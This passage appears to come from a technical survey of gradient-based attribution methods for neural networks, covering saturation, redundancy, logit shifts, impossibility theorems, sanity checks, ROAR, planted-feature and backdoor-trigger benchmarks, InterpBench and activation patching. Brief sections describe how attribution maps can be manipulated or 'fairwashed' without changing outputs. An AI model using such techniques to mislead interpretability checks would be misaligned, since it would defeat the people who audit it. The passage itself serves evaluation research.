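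All these bounds assume a smooth function. A network of linear layers and ReLUs consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists and the second-order correction adds nothing. At a saturated point, derivatives of every order can be zero even though replacing the value with a distant one would change the output. Derivatives at one point therefore do not bound the effect of a replacement unless we know more about the function between the original and replacement values. How much trained transformers curve over such distances is an empirical question.

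### A steep slope in an activation that never varies

Suppose a network computes $y = x + 100h$, and $h$ equals 1 on every input. The derivative of $y$ is 100 with respect to $h$ and 1 with respect to $x$. The function is linear, so the first-order approximation is exact. Copying $h$ from one input to another leaves $y$ unchanged because $h$ is 1 on both, but setting $h$ to zero lowers $y$ by 100.

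Both experiments are correct. The output does depend on $h$ being 1 and not 0, but $h$ carries no information about the input, so it fails the definition of causal use. The derivative alone does not measure use, but first-order scores that include the size of the change get both results right. The derivative times the difference between two inputs' activations is $100 \cdot 0 = 0$, which matches the copying experiment, and gradient times input is $100 \cdot 1 = 100$, which matches the zeroing experiment.

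*Null importance* (2026) gives a definition of causal relevance that makes the dependence on range explicit. The relevance of a feature $X_j$ is the largest difference between output distributions that any two settings of the feature can produce:

$$R_j = \sup_{x_j,\, x_j' \in \mathcal{X}_j} D\big(P(Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)),\; P(Y \mid do(X_j = x_j'))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_j$ is the set of values the feature can take, and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. Under this definition, the relevance of $h$ is zero if we allow only the value 1 and positive if we also allow 0.

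Few neurons in a real network are perfectly constant, but an activation with thousands of entries may hardly vary along some directions. Training does little to control the derivatives along those directions. Return to the data where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and consider the functions

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ for every input in the data. The functions $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ then all return $x_1$ on the data, whatever the value of $c$, but their gradient is $(1 + c, -c)$. With $c = 100$ the gradient is $(101, -100)$, and accuracy on the data cannot rule this function out. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about Shapley values. When all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, changing the function away from the diagonal can change the scores while every prediction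 on the data stays the same.

A partial remedy is to multiply each derivative by how much its activation typically varies. If $h$ had a standard deviation of 0.01 and $x$ had one of 5, the scaled scores would be 1 and 5, so $x$ would rank above $h$. This scaling accounts for differences in range, but it doesn't show what information the variation carries.

### Redundant causes

A zero derivative is not good evidence that an activation is unimportant. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network that computes $y = \min(1, a + b)$. At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, where the function is flat, so the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Setting either input to zero reduces the sum to 1 and leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0.

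This goes beyond ordinary saturation because intervening on a single input also does not reveal the effect. Someone who checked the gradients by removing each input in turn would get zero from both methods and might conclude that neither input matters. The second-order term would not help, because the function is flat in every direction around $(1, 1)$.

Integrated gradients does detect both inputs. Along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, both derivatives are 1 until the sum reaches 1 at the halfway point and 0 after that, so each input scores 0.5. But each input would also score 0.5 if the two contributed separately, as in $y = (a + b)/2$.

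| Function at (1, 1) | Derivative for $a$ | Fall in $y$ if $a$ is removed | Fall in $y$ if both are removed | Integrated gradient for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a + b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(a + b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and the joint removal give the same results for both functions. Only the derivative and the single removal differ, so identifying redundancy requires a combination of tests. Integrated gradients also succeeds only if the baseline removes both inputs. With a baseline of $(0, 1)$, where only $a$ is missing, both inputs score 0.

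Searching for redundant pairs by experiment takes a lot of compute. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and redundancy can involve larger groups. Removing a component from a trained network can also fail to reveal its role, because later components can compensate for the removal (self-repair).

It is not obvious whether to say that the network uses $a$. Later computation takes $a$ as input, but the output depends on it only when $b$ is small enough. The claim that the network uses $a$ and $b$ together is much easier to defend, and the result of removing both supports it.

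Redundancy also makes it hard to rank features consistently across networks. If two features always move together, training can put the weight on either one, so a ranking that correctly describes each network may differ between equally accurate networks. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, so one way to avoid the conflict is to leave some pairs tied.

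### Effects that cancel

Suppose an activation $h$ reaches the output by two paths, one that adds $2h$ and one that subtracts $2h$. The total derivative is $2 - 2 = 0$, and replacing $h$ with any other value does not change the output. Unlike in the redundant case, no second activation is masking the effect.

By the definition of causal use, the network does not use $h$ for this output, because the output does not depend on $h$ even though two later computations take it as input. $h$ is still a direct cause of the output, like $x_2$ in the earlier example of cancelling routes. The derivatives along the two paths are +2 and −2, and the backward pass computes both before adding them. Someone studying a network's internal wiring would want the separate derivatives, while someone studying which activations control the output would want the sum.

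Averaging Jacobians over many texts can also hide an effect, because derivatives of opposite sign cancel. Let $y = 2sh$, where $s$ is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. The derivative with respect to $h$ is then +2 or −2, and its average is 0, although changing $h$ changes the output on every input. Averaging the absolute values gives 2 but discards the direction of the effect.

### Changing the logits but not the predictions

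The choice between differentiating a logit and differentiating a probability matters because of the softmax function, which converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities. The formula is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

and adding the same number $g$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^g$, which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function of the input. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit adds $\nabla g(x)$ to every logit's gradient and leaves all the probabilities as they were.

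For example, let a classifier with two classes have logits $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$. The gradient of $f_1$ is $(1, 0)$, and the probabilities depend only on $x_1$. Now add $100x_2$ to both logits. The gradient of $f_1$ becomes $(1, 100)$, and a saliency map would show $x_2$ as far more important than $x_1$. But the classifier gives the same probabilities as before on every input, so $x_2$ still has no effect on them.

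*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a large image classifier, VGG19. In the altered network, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of the picture's content. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

This problem is different from the approximation errors in the Taylor expansion. The gradient $(1, 100)$ describes the first logit exactly, even for large changes. It is misleading only as a measure of the effect on the model's predictions. One solution is to differentiate the difference between two logits, where $g$ cancels. In the example, the gradient of $f_1 - f_2$ is $(1, 0)$ before and after the change. Among the Jacobian Scopes, Semantic Scope has this weakness because it uses a single logit. Fisher Scope avoids it because its matrix $F$ gives no weight to changes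 that shift all the logits equally.

Differentiating the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, also removes $g$. But Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradient of the loss is close to zero when the model is very confident. They also show that a small ripple in the loss can change this gradient greatly. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ and its derivative by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the derivative can change by 1,000.

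Although logit gradients can be so arbitrary, those of ordinary classifiers often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because they reflect the data more than the classification. A logit can be read as the logarithm of how common an image is within a class, up to a constant, and its gradient then points towards more typical images of that class. To test this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an added objective that improved this implicit model of the data. They used gradients from these networks and from an ordinary classifier to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the result. The ordinary classifier stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using a specially trained network's gradients than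 when they were chosen using its own. An attribution map can therefore do well on a pixel-removal test without coming from the network under test.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against tools based on logit gradients, but the practical evidence is mixed. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant part of an image better when applied to logits than to probabilities, possibly in part because probability gradients vanish at high confidence. The mathematical result shows what can happen to a logit's gradient, but not how large the shared component $g$ is in unaltered networks.

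### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a broader negative result that covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. For questions about how a model behaves near an input, these scores can do no better than random guessing.

The theorem requires the scores to be complete, meaning that they sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value. They must also be linear, so the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The class of possible models must include functions made of several linear pieces, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. The question must concern a neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood.

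The idea of the proof is already visible with one feature. Take the input $x = 2$ and the baseline 0, and compare three small ReLU networks:

$$f_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \quad f_B = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \quad f_C = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

All three functions return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal this difference, so the score is 1 for all three. But the score doesn't show what happens if $x$ rises slightly above 2, which increases $f_A$, leaves $f_B$ unchanged and decreases $f_C$.

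The general construction works the same way. It starts with any two behaviours for the model near the input, then changes each function outside that neighbourhood so that its value at the baseline produces any chosen score. For several features, the model is a sum of one function per feature, and linearity allows each feature to be treated separately. The two resulting models have identical scores but behave differently near the input.

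Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model has some local property, such as an output that rises with $x$. Because both models have the same scores, any decision rule, even a randomized one, returns "yes" with the same probability $q$ for each. The rule is therefore right with probability $q$ for the model that has the property and $1 - q$ for the one that does not. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is at most $1/2$, and no rule based on the scores alone can beat a coin toss in the worst case.

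The argument also applies to activations inside a network, since the later layers are a function of the activation. A high integrated gradient for a representation does not guarantee that slightly strengthening the representation would strengthen the behaviour.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that trained networks resemble the constructed ones or that the scores are usually wrong in practice. The score of 1 in the example correctly measures how much the output changes between the baseline and the input. The theorem is an objection to using that score to answer questions about local behaviour.

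The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. At $x = 2$ it is 1 for $f_A$, 0 for $f_B$ and −1 for $f_C$, and each value is correct for a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the gradient separately and find that it is reliable when the change is small enough, but the gradient alone is not enough to determine how small. For $f_C$, the slope stays at −1 down to $x = 1$, where it switches to 2, and one cannot tell from the derivative at $x = 2$ where that switch occurs.

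The theorem also does not rule out testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating a concrete question and answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For example, it takes two forward runs to check whether raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output. This is less convenient than scoring every input with one backward pass, but it measures the actual change in output.

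Later work has questioned the theorem's premises. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity from the usual axioms. It assigns scores to indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, and adds those scores up for more complicated models. Methods like this can fall outside the theorem, but that does not make their scores informative about local behaviour, since a method that gives every feature a score of zero is also linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is more practical and gives a checklist for reporting the choices behind a score, including its baseline and path. A reader who knows these choices can at least work out what the score measures.

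### When a gradient is informative

Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to the plain gradient. They ask how much an explanation adds to what we already know about a function. Suppose we know that $f$ belongs to some class of functions, and we know its value at a point $x_0$. Many functions in the class will have that value at $x_0$, and they call an explanation informative if the functions that also match the explanation form a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1 at randomly chosen points (the Rademacher complexity).

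If we know that the function is linear, its gradient is as informative as possible, because the value and gradient at one point determine the whole function. If we know only that it is differentiable and bounded, the gradient is not informative at all. The proof takes any function that fits the random labels and alters it near $x_0$ to give it the required gradient there. The altered region can be small enough to miss every labelled point, so the fit is unchanged. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out some candidate functions without making the set of candidates less complex.

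The same argument works for functions that are almost linear. If a function may depart from a straight line by some tiny amount, it can have a ripple like the sine wave of Srinivas and Fleuret, and its gradient at one point may describe only the ripple. Limiting the steepness of the function does not fix this. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it changes:

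$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) \rVert \leq \beta \lVert x - y \rVert.$$

This condition also limits the error of a first-order estimate for a change $\delta$ to at most $\beta \lVert \delta \rVert^2 / 2$. For the function $a - a^2$, $\beta$ is 2, so the bound for a change of 1 is 1, which is exactly the error in the earlier example. If the derivative were 10 with the same $\beta$, a change of 1 would raise the output by at least 9.

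The positive results count any reduction in complexity as informative, however slight, so a gradient can be informative in this sense without answering a user's question. The negative results depend on what we know about the function in advance. Someone studying a trained network need not treat it as an arbitrary differentiable function, and evidence that it is nearly linear over the relevant range would make its gradients much more useful.

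Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply such evidence by reporting the gradient together with a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this fuller explanation is informative when the function's steepness is bounded, even without a limit on curvature elsewhere.

Such a limit is hard to obtain for a large network. Zhang and Wang decline to state one for a whole transformer, because bounds on curvature can multiply from layer to layer. Instead, they estimate how fast the Hessian changes by probing it at three points between the old activation and the new one. The probes can miss a sharp bend between those points, and they already take more computation than the single backward pass needed for first-order scores.

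## Tests on randomised, retrained and purpose-built networks

The mathematical results show what can happen to a derivative, but not how often it happens in the networks people train. To find out, researchers have computed scores in cases where they know something about the right answer. Sometimes they know only that a score should depend on what the network has learned. In other cases, they have built the network themselves to use a particular mechanism. Most of the early tests scored image pixels, so they provide only indirect evidence about internal representations.

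### Replacing the trained weights

An edge detector uses a fixed formula to mark sharp changes in brightness. Its output can look like a convincing saliency map, but it does not depend on the network being studied. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether real saliency methods share this defect. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the new maps with the originals. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input in one version, and a single layer at a time in another. The networks were Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

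The plain gradient passed because its maps changed substantially. GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer, also passed. Guided backpropagation failed, since its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

Guided backpropagation is a modified backward pass that sets negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU. This can discard what a network has learned. If the two-unit network's output is changed to $y = h_1 - 3h_2$, the gradient at $(2, 1)$ is $(2, -4)$, but guided backpropagation sets the −3 to zero and gives $(2, -1)$. If the weight were −300, the gradient would be $(2, -301)$, and guided backpropagation would still give $(2, -1)$.

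The scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the network, but a person looking at the maps could easily have missed this. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For these two methods, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But when they ignored the signs of the scores, much of the similarity remained, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Because both methods multiply by the input, a digit on a black background still looks like a digit when the weights are random.

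In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Gradient maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

A score must pass such a test to support a claim about use, because a score that ignores the weights cannot distinguish a network that uses a feature from one that does not. But passing is not sufficient. In the earlier network $y = x + 100h$, $h$ never varies and carries no information, yet the gradient passes because it changes when the weight on $h$ is randomised. A score that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass.

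Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that failing a randomisation test doesn't necessarily mean a saliency map is wrong. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight it. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case its map should highlight the digit too, and the two maps would match without either being wrong. The choice of task affects both the trained weights and the test images, which confounds the comparison.

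They therefore designed tasks on which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random network would. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with several objects, its maps also highlighted the correct one. The plain gradient did equally well.

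These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always insensitive to training. Its maps are still uninformative on ordinary photographs, where a random network gives nearly the same map as a trained one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more generally that the result of such a check applies only to the combination of method, network and task tested. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed once the task was suitable.

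Randomisation can also test claims about internal representations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper collects cases in which probes, circuit searches and other methods gave plausible results on random networks. In its own demonstration, a simple probe applied to the activations of a language model with random weights recovered some information about whether film reviews were positive. An effect can therefore be large compared with chance but no larger than in a network that has learned nothing. The paper recommends comparing every finding with the result on a randomised network of the same design, though it describes passing this comparison as "a low bar".

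### Changing the map but not the output

Randomisation changes the network and asks whether the map changes too. The opposite test keeps the network and its output fixed and asks whether the map stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that it need not. They took an image $x$, chose an unrelated target map $h^t$, and searched for a slightly altered image $x'$ that minimised

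$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ gives the map, $g$ gives the network's outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of the two terms. They ran this search on 100 images for each of six methods, including the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, using the image classifier VGG-16. After a few thousand steps, the maps closely resembled their targets. One picture of a dog, for example, had the map of a cat. The changes to the images were barely visible, every image kept its classification, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

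A function of two inputs can behave the same way. The maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. It equals 1.01 at both $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, but its gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first point and $(0, 1)$ at the second. The points with a given output form a line with a sharp corner, where the gradient changes direction. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for smooth networks. Moving along a surface of constant output changes the gradient, rescaled to length 1, by at most the distance travelled times the surface's greatest curvature.

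Their remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, when computing the map:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the corners rounder. With $\beta = 1$, the gradients in the example become $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ and $(0.4975, 0.5025)$, so the two nearby points get nearly the same scores. In the experiments, smoothing largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. The smoothed scores describe a slightly different network from the one that produced the output, but they can better predict the effect of larger changes. Raising $x_2$ by 1 from $(1.01, 1)$ raises the maximum by 0.99, while the original gradient predicts no change.

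Researchers disagree about what these manipulations show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats them as evidence that attributions are not determined by the questions they are supposed to answer, since a change that preserves the answers should also preserve the attribution. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, call for tests that reveal weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network. Their concern fits the example of the maximum, where both gradients are correct and the function responds differently at the two points. Dombrowski and colleagues also constrained only the outputs, so the internal activations could change, and a changed map could accurately describe a changed computation.

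The experiments show that a map for one image may not apply to another that looks identical. They provide less evidence about how often this happens by accident, because they used images found by searching specifically for misleading maps.

Someone who controls the training could also manipulate the network itself to produce misleading maps. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that, if the data lie on a surface within the input space, one can freely choose the derivatives perpendicular to that surface without changing any output on it. The function $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ from the previous section is a simple case.

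### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct check on a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls, though the fall may have little to do with the information in those pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of ResNet-50 on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

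The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") uses each attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five new networks from scratch on the result. A good ranking puts the useful pixels first, so replacing them should greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

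The signs of the scores may explain part of the poor result. If a ranking runs from the most positive score to the most negative, a pixel with a strongly negative derivative comes last, even though the output is very sensitive to it. Squaring the scores before ranking made all three basic methods slightly better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. A case where accuracy does not fall is harder to interpret. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that relies only on $x_1$ when $x_2$ would do just as well. A correct map highlights $x_1$, and ROAR removes it. The retrained network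 then learns to use $x_2$ and is equally accurate, so the correct map fails the test. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

ROAR therefore measures whether some network can learn to predict the label from the remaining pixels. It does not show what the original network used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution map can score better on the RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) benchmark after losing information about the network. They blurred maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another smoothing filter improved it in 74.

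The reason seems to be that ROAR favours removing pixels in compact patches. In a photograph, the neighbours of a missing pixel often reveal roughly what it was, whereas a large hole can hide a whole object. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs that involved no attribution method at all, and measured the accuracy of retrained networks:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
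|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle is a far better explanation by ROAR's standard, although neither choice depends on a network. SmoothGrad's squared variant may do well for a similar reason. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

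In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained one set of networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients in absolute value and another on only those with the smallest. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful when the networks kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. The pixels with the largest gradients were more useful for a simpler network trained on photographs of house numbers, and for networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer despite small input changes designed to mislead it. This comparison also relies on retraining, so Shah and colleagues then built a data set in which they knew where the useful information was.

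### Images with a planted answer

Shah and colleagues' data set, BlockMNIST, consists of images with two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same square pattern and carries no information about the class. The blocks' order is random. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and almost none of their predictions changed when the researchers set every pixel in the square pattern to zero.

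The gradients of standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and little of the pattern. Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' gradients were marking every place where a digit could appear in the data set. To test this, they trained new standard networks on images where the digit was always on top. The gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit.

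A simplified version shows why this happens. Suppose there are ten inputs. In each example, one of the first five is +1 or −1, the other nine are zero, and the label is the sign of the nonzero input. The function $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every example correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the rest, even when only $x_3$ is nonzero. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same pattern of gradients when it separates the two classes by the largest possible margin.

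These gradients accurately measure sensitivity, because raising $x_1$ would change the output just as much as raising $x_3$. They don't show which input produced this particular output. Gradient times input does so here, correctly giving all the credit to $x_3$. The same distinction matters for the images. Setting the square pattern to zero did not change the predictions, but a network that looks for digits in both positions would probably respond if a second digit replaced the pattern. Whether the gradient in that block is misleading therefore depends on whether one is asking about replacing the pattern with zeros or with a digit.

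Zhou and colleagues changed both the labels and the images so that they knew which feature an accurate network must use. They first assigned random labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict the label. Then they altered the images that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. Any network whose accuracy on this data is much better than 50% must be using the alteration. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$.

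Researchers trained 100 networks on images with five types of alteration: blurring, changes in brightness or hue, pixel noise and watermarks. Of these networks, 70% were more than 95% accurate. A correct map for such a network should put nearly all its attribution inside the altered region, but none of the five attribution methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. As the networks became more accurate during training, they had to rely more on the alteration, but for most methods and alterations the share of attribution in the altered region rose only slightly or erratically.

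A network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. If it does, a map for an unmarked image should highlight the place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted attribution to that place as correct, but the methods often failed to highlight it.

This design gives much better evidence about use than ROAR, because it constrains the network that produces the map. It still doesn't show how the network processes the altered region. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use such networks for a "dry run", checking that a method can find a flaw they have planted before they rely on it to find unknown ones. The backdoor benchmark of Yang and colleagues, cited in the previous section, follows the same principle, with a hidden trigger as the planted feature.

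### Networks with weights set by hand

When a feature is planted in the data, training still determines how the network uses it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty for simple cases by setting the weights by hand. Each network isolates one difficulty. In one, a categorical input cancels the effect of a continuous one. In another, some inputs add the same amount to every logit, which makes logit gradients misleading about the prediction. A third depends on an input for which zero is a meaningful value, like a heart rate of zero in a medical prediction, but gradient times input always scores that value as zero.

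Lee and colleagues applied common methods to these networks and found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented one of the methods. Testing on small networks with known answers can therefore reveal errors in the code as well as flaws in a method.

Some of the tests involve a judgement about what a score should do. One uses functions like $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$, whose slope is 0 below $x = 100$ and 1 above it, and penalises scores that change sharply when the input changes slightly. It can therefore penalise a method for reporting the local sensitivity accurately.

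*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses trained networks and derives the correct attribution scores from the formulas that generated the labels. Its artificial data sets have 20 input features and three classes. In the simplest, five features determine the label, apart from some added noise, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The correct scores for this data set follow directly from the formula. For the two nonlinear data sets, the benchmark measures the formula's slopes by changing each input by 0.0001, then multiplies each slope by the corresponding input value.

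These reference answers describe the formula, but the trained network may compute something else. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to artificial benchmarks in general, and it applies here because the networks classified only about 92%, 85% and 84% of the test examples correctly. *AGOP-IxG* evaluates the scores only on correctly classified examples, but a network can compute the right class without using the formula. In the nonlinear cases, the reference answer is itself a first-order score, so a method that matches it has recovered only the formula's local slopes.

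### Transformers with a known circuit

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carries out a particular task. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had specified in advance. For each of 85 of them, they wrote a short program and used the tool Tracr to compile it into a transformer that carries it out step by step. Compiled transformers are very different from ordinary ones, with most of their weights equal to zero, so they used each one as a template for training a more realistic transformer.

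They assigned each part of the program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value from another input, made the corresponding replacement in the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also replaced the activations of components outside the circuit and penalised any resulting change in the output, because those components could otherwise still take part in the computation. They trained the network until it passed both tests on every validation example.

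Networks built to implement a known program come much closer to providing a known answer about causal use than networks with a planted watermark do. On inputs within the range of the training task, replacing a component in the circuit has the effect expected from the program, and replacing one outside it leaves the output unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to test five methods of finding circuits. ACDC makes actual replacements to test connections and discards those that have little effect. Edge attribution patching estimates these effects to first order instead, and a variant averages the derivatives at 10 points, like integrated gradients. The researchers measured how reliably each method ranked true connections above false ones.

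Plain edge attribution patching did poorly and was significantly worse than ACDC. The integrated version was not significantly different from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods are equally good, but with only 16 networks the test could have missed a modest difference.

They found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every test. Saturation could explain both the small gradients and the better results of the integrated version. But small gradients alone would not explain a bad ranking, because making every gradient 1,000 times smaller would leave the order of the connections unchanged. Either saturation weakened the scores of some true connections more than others, or something else contributed to the errors.

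The benchmark also has a weakness, because whether a component belongs in the correct circuit can depend on the value that replaces its activation. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of copying them from another input, some components outside the intended circuits affected the output. Training had only encouraged these components to stay constant on the task, so they could still contribute a fixed amount, like the constant unit $h$ in $y = x + 100h$.

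Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that fails on these small networks will not work on the largest language models. That inference is doubtful if the networks' very small gradients are a side effect of how they were trained, because a method could then fail on these networks and still work on an ordinary one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best average performance on the later MIB benchmark, and that other attribution-based methods are competitive.

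Success on InterpBench may not carry over to large models either. Each InterpBench network performs a single task and has too few features for them to share neurons, as features in large models often do. Training also discourages backup components. It penalises a network when changing one component's activation doesn't change the output as the program predicts, which would happen if a second component took over. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how a method copes with redundancy.

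## First-order estimates compared with actual replacements

Researchers can check the score for any single activation directly by replacing the activation, running the rest of the network and measuring the change in output. This check doesn't require knowing the correct circuit in advance, which researchers know for purpose-built networks but not for ordinary language models. In tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters, some first-order estimates were almost exact and others had the wrong sign.

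### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with the language model GPT-2 Small and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". Nanda calls the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The output is a single number, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". One patch then takes three steps:

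1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt up to a chosen point, such as the residual stream at one layer and token position. Overwrite the activation there with the stored one and let the later layers compute from it.
3. Compare the logit difference with its value in an unaltered corrupted run.

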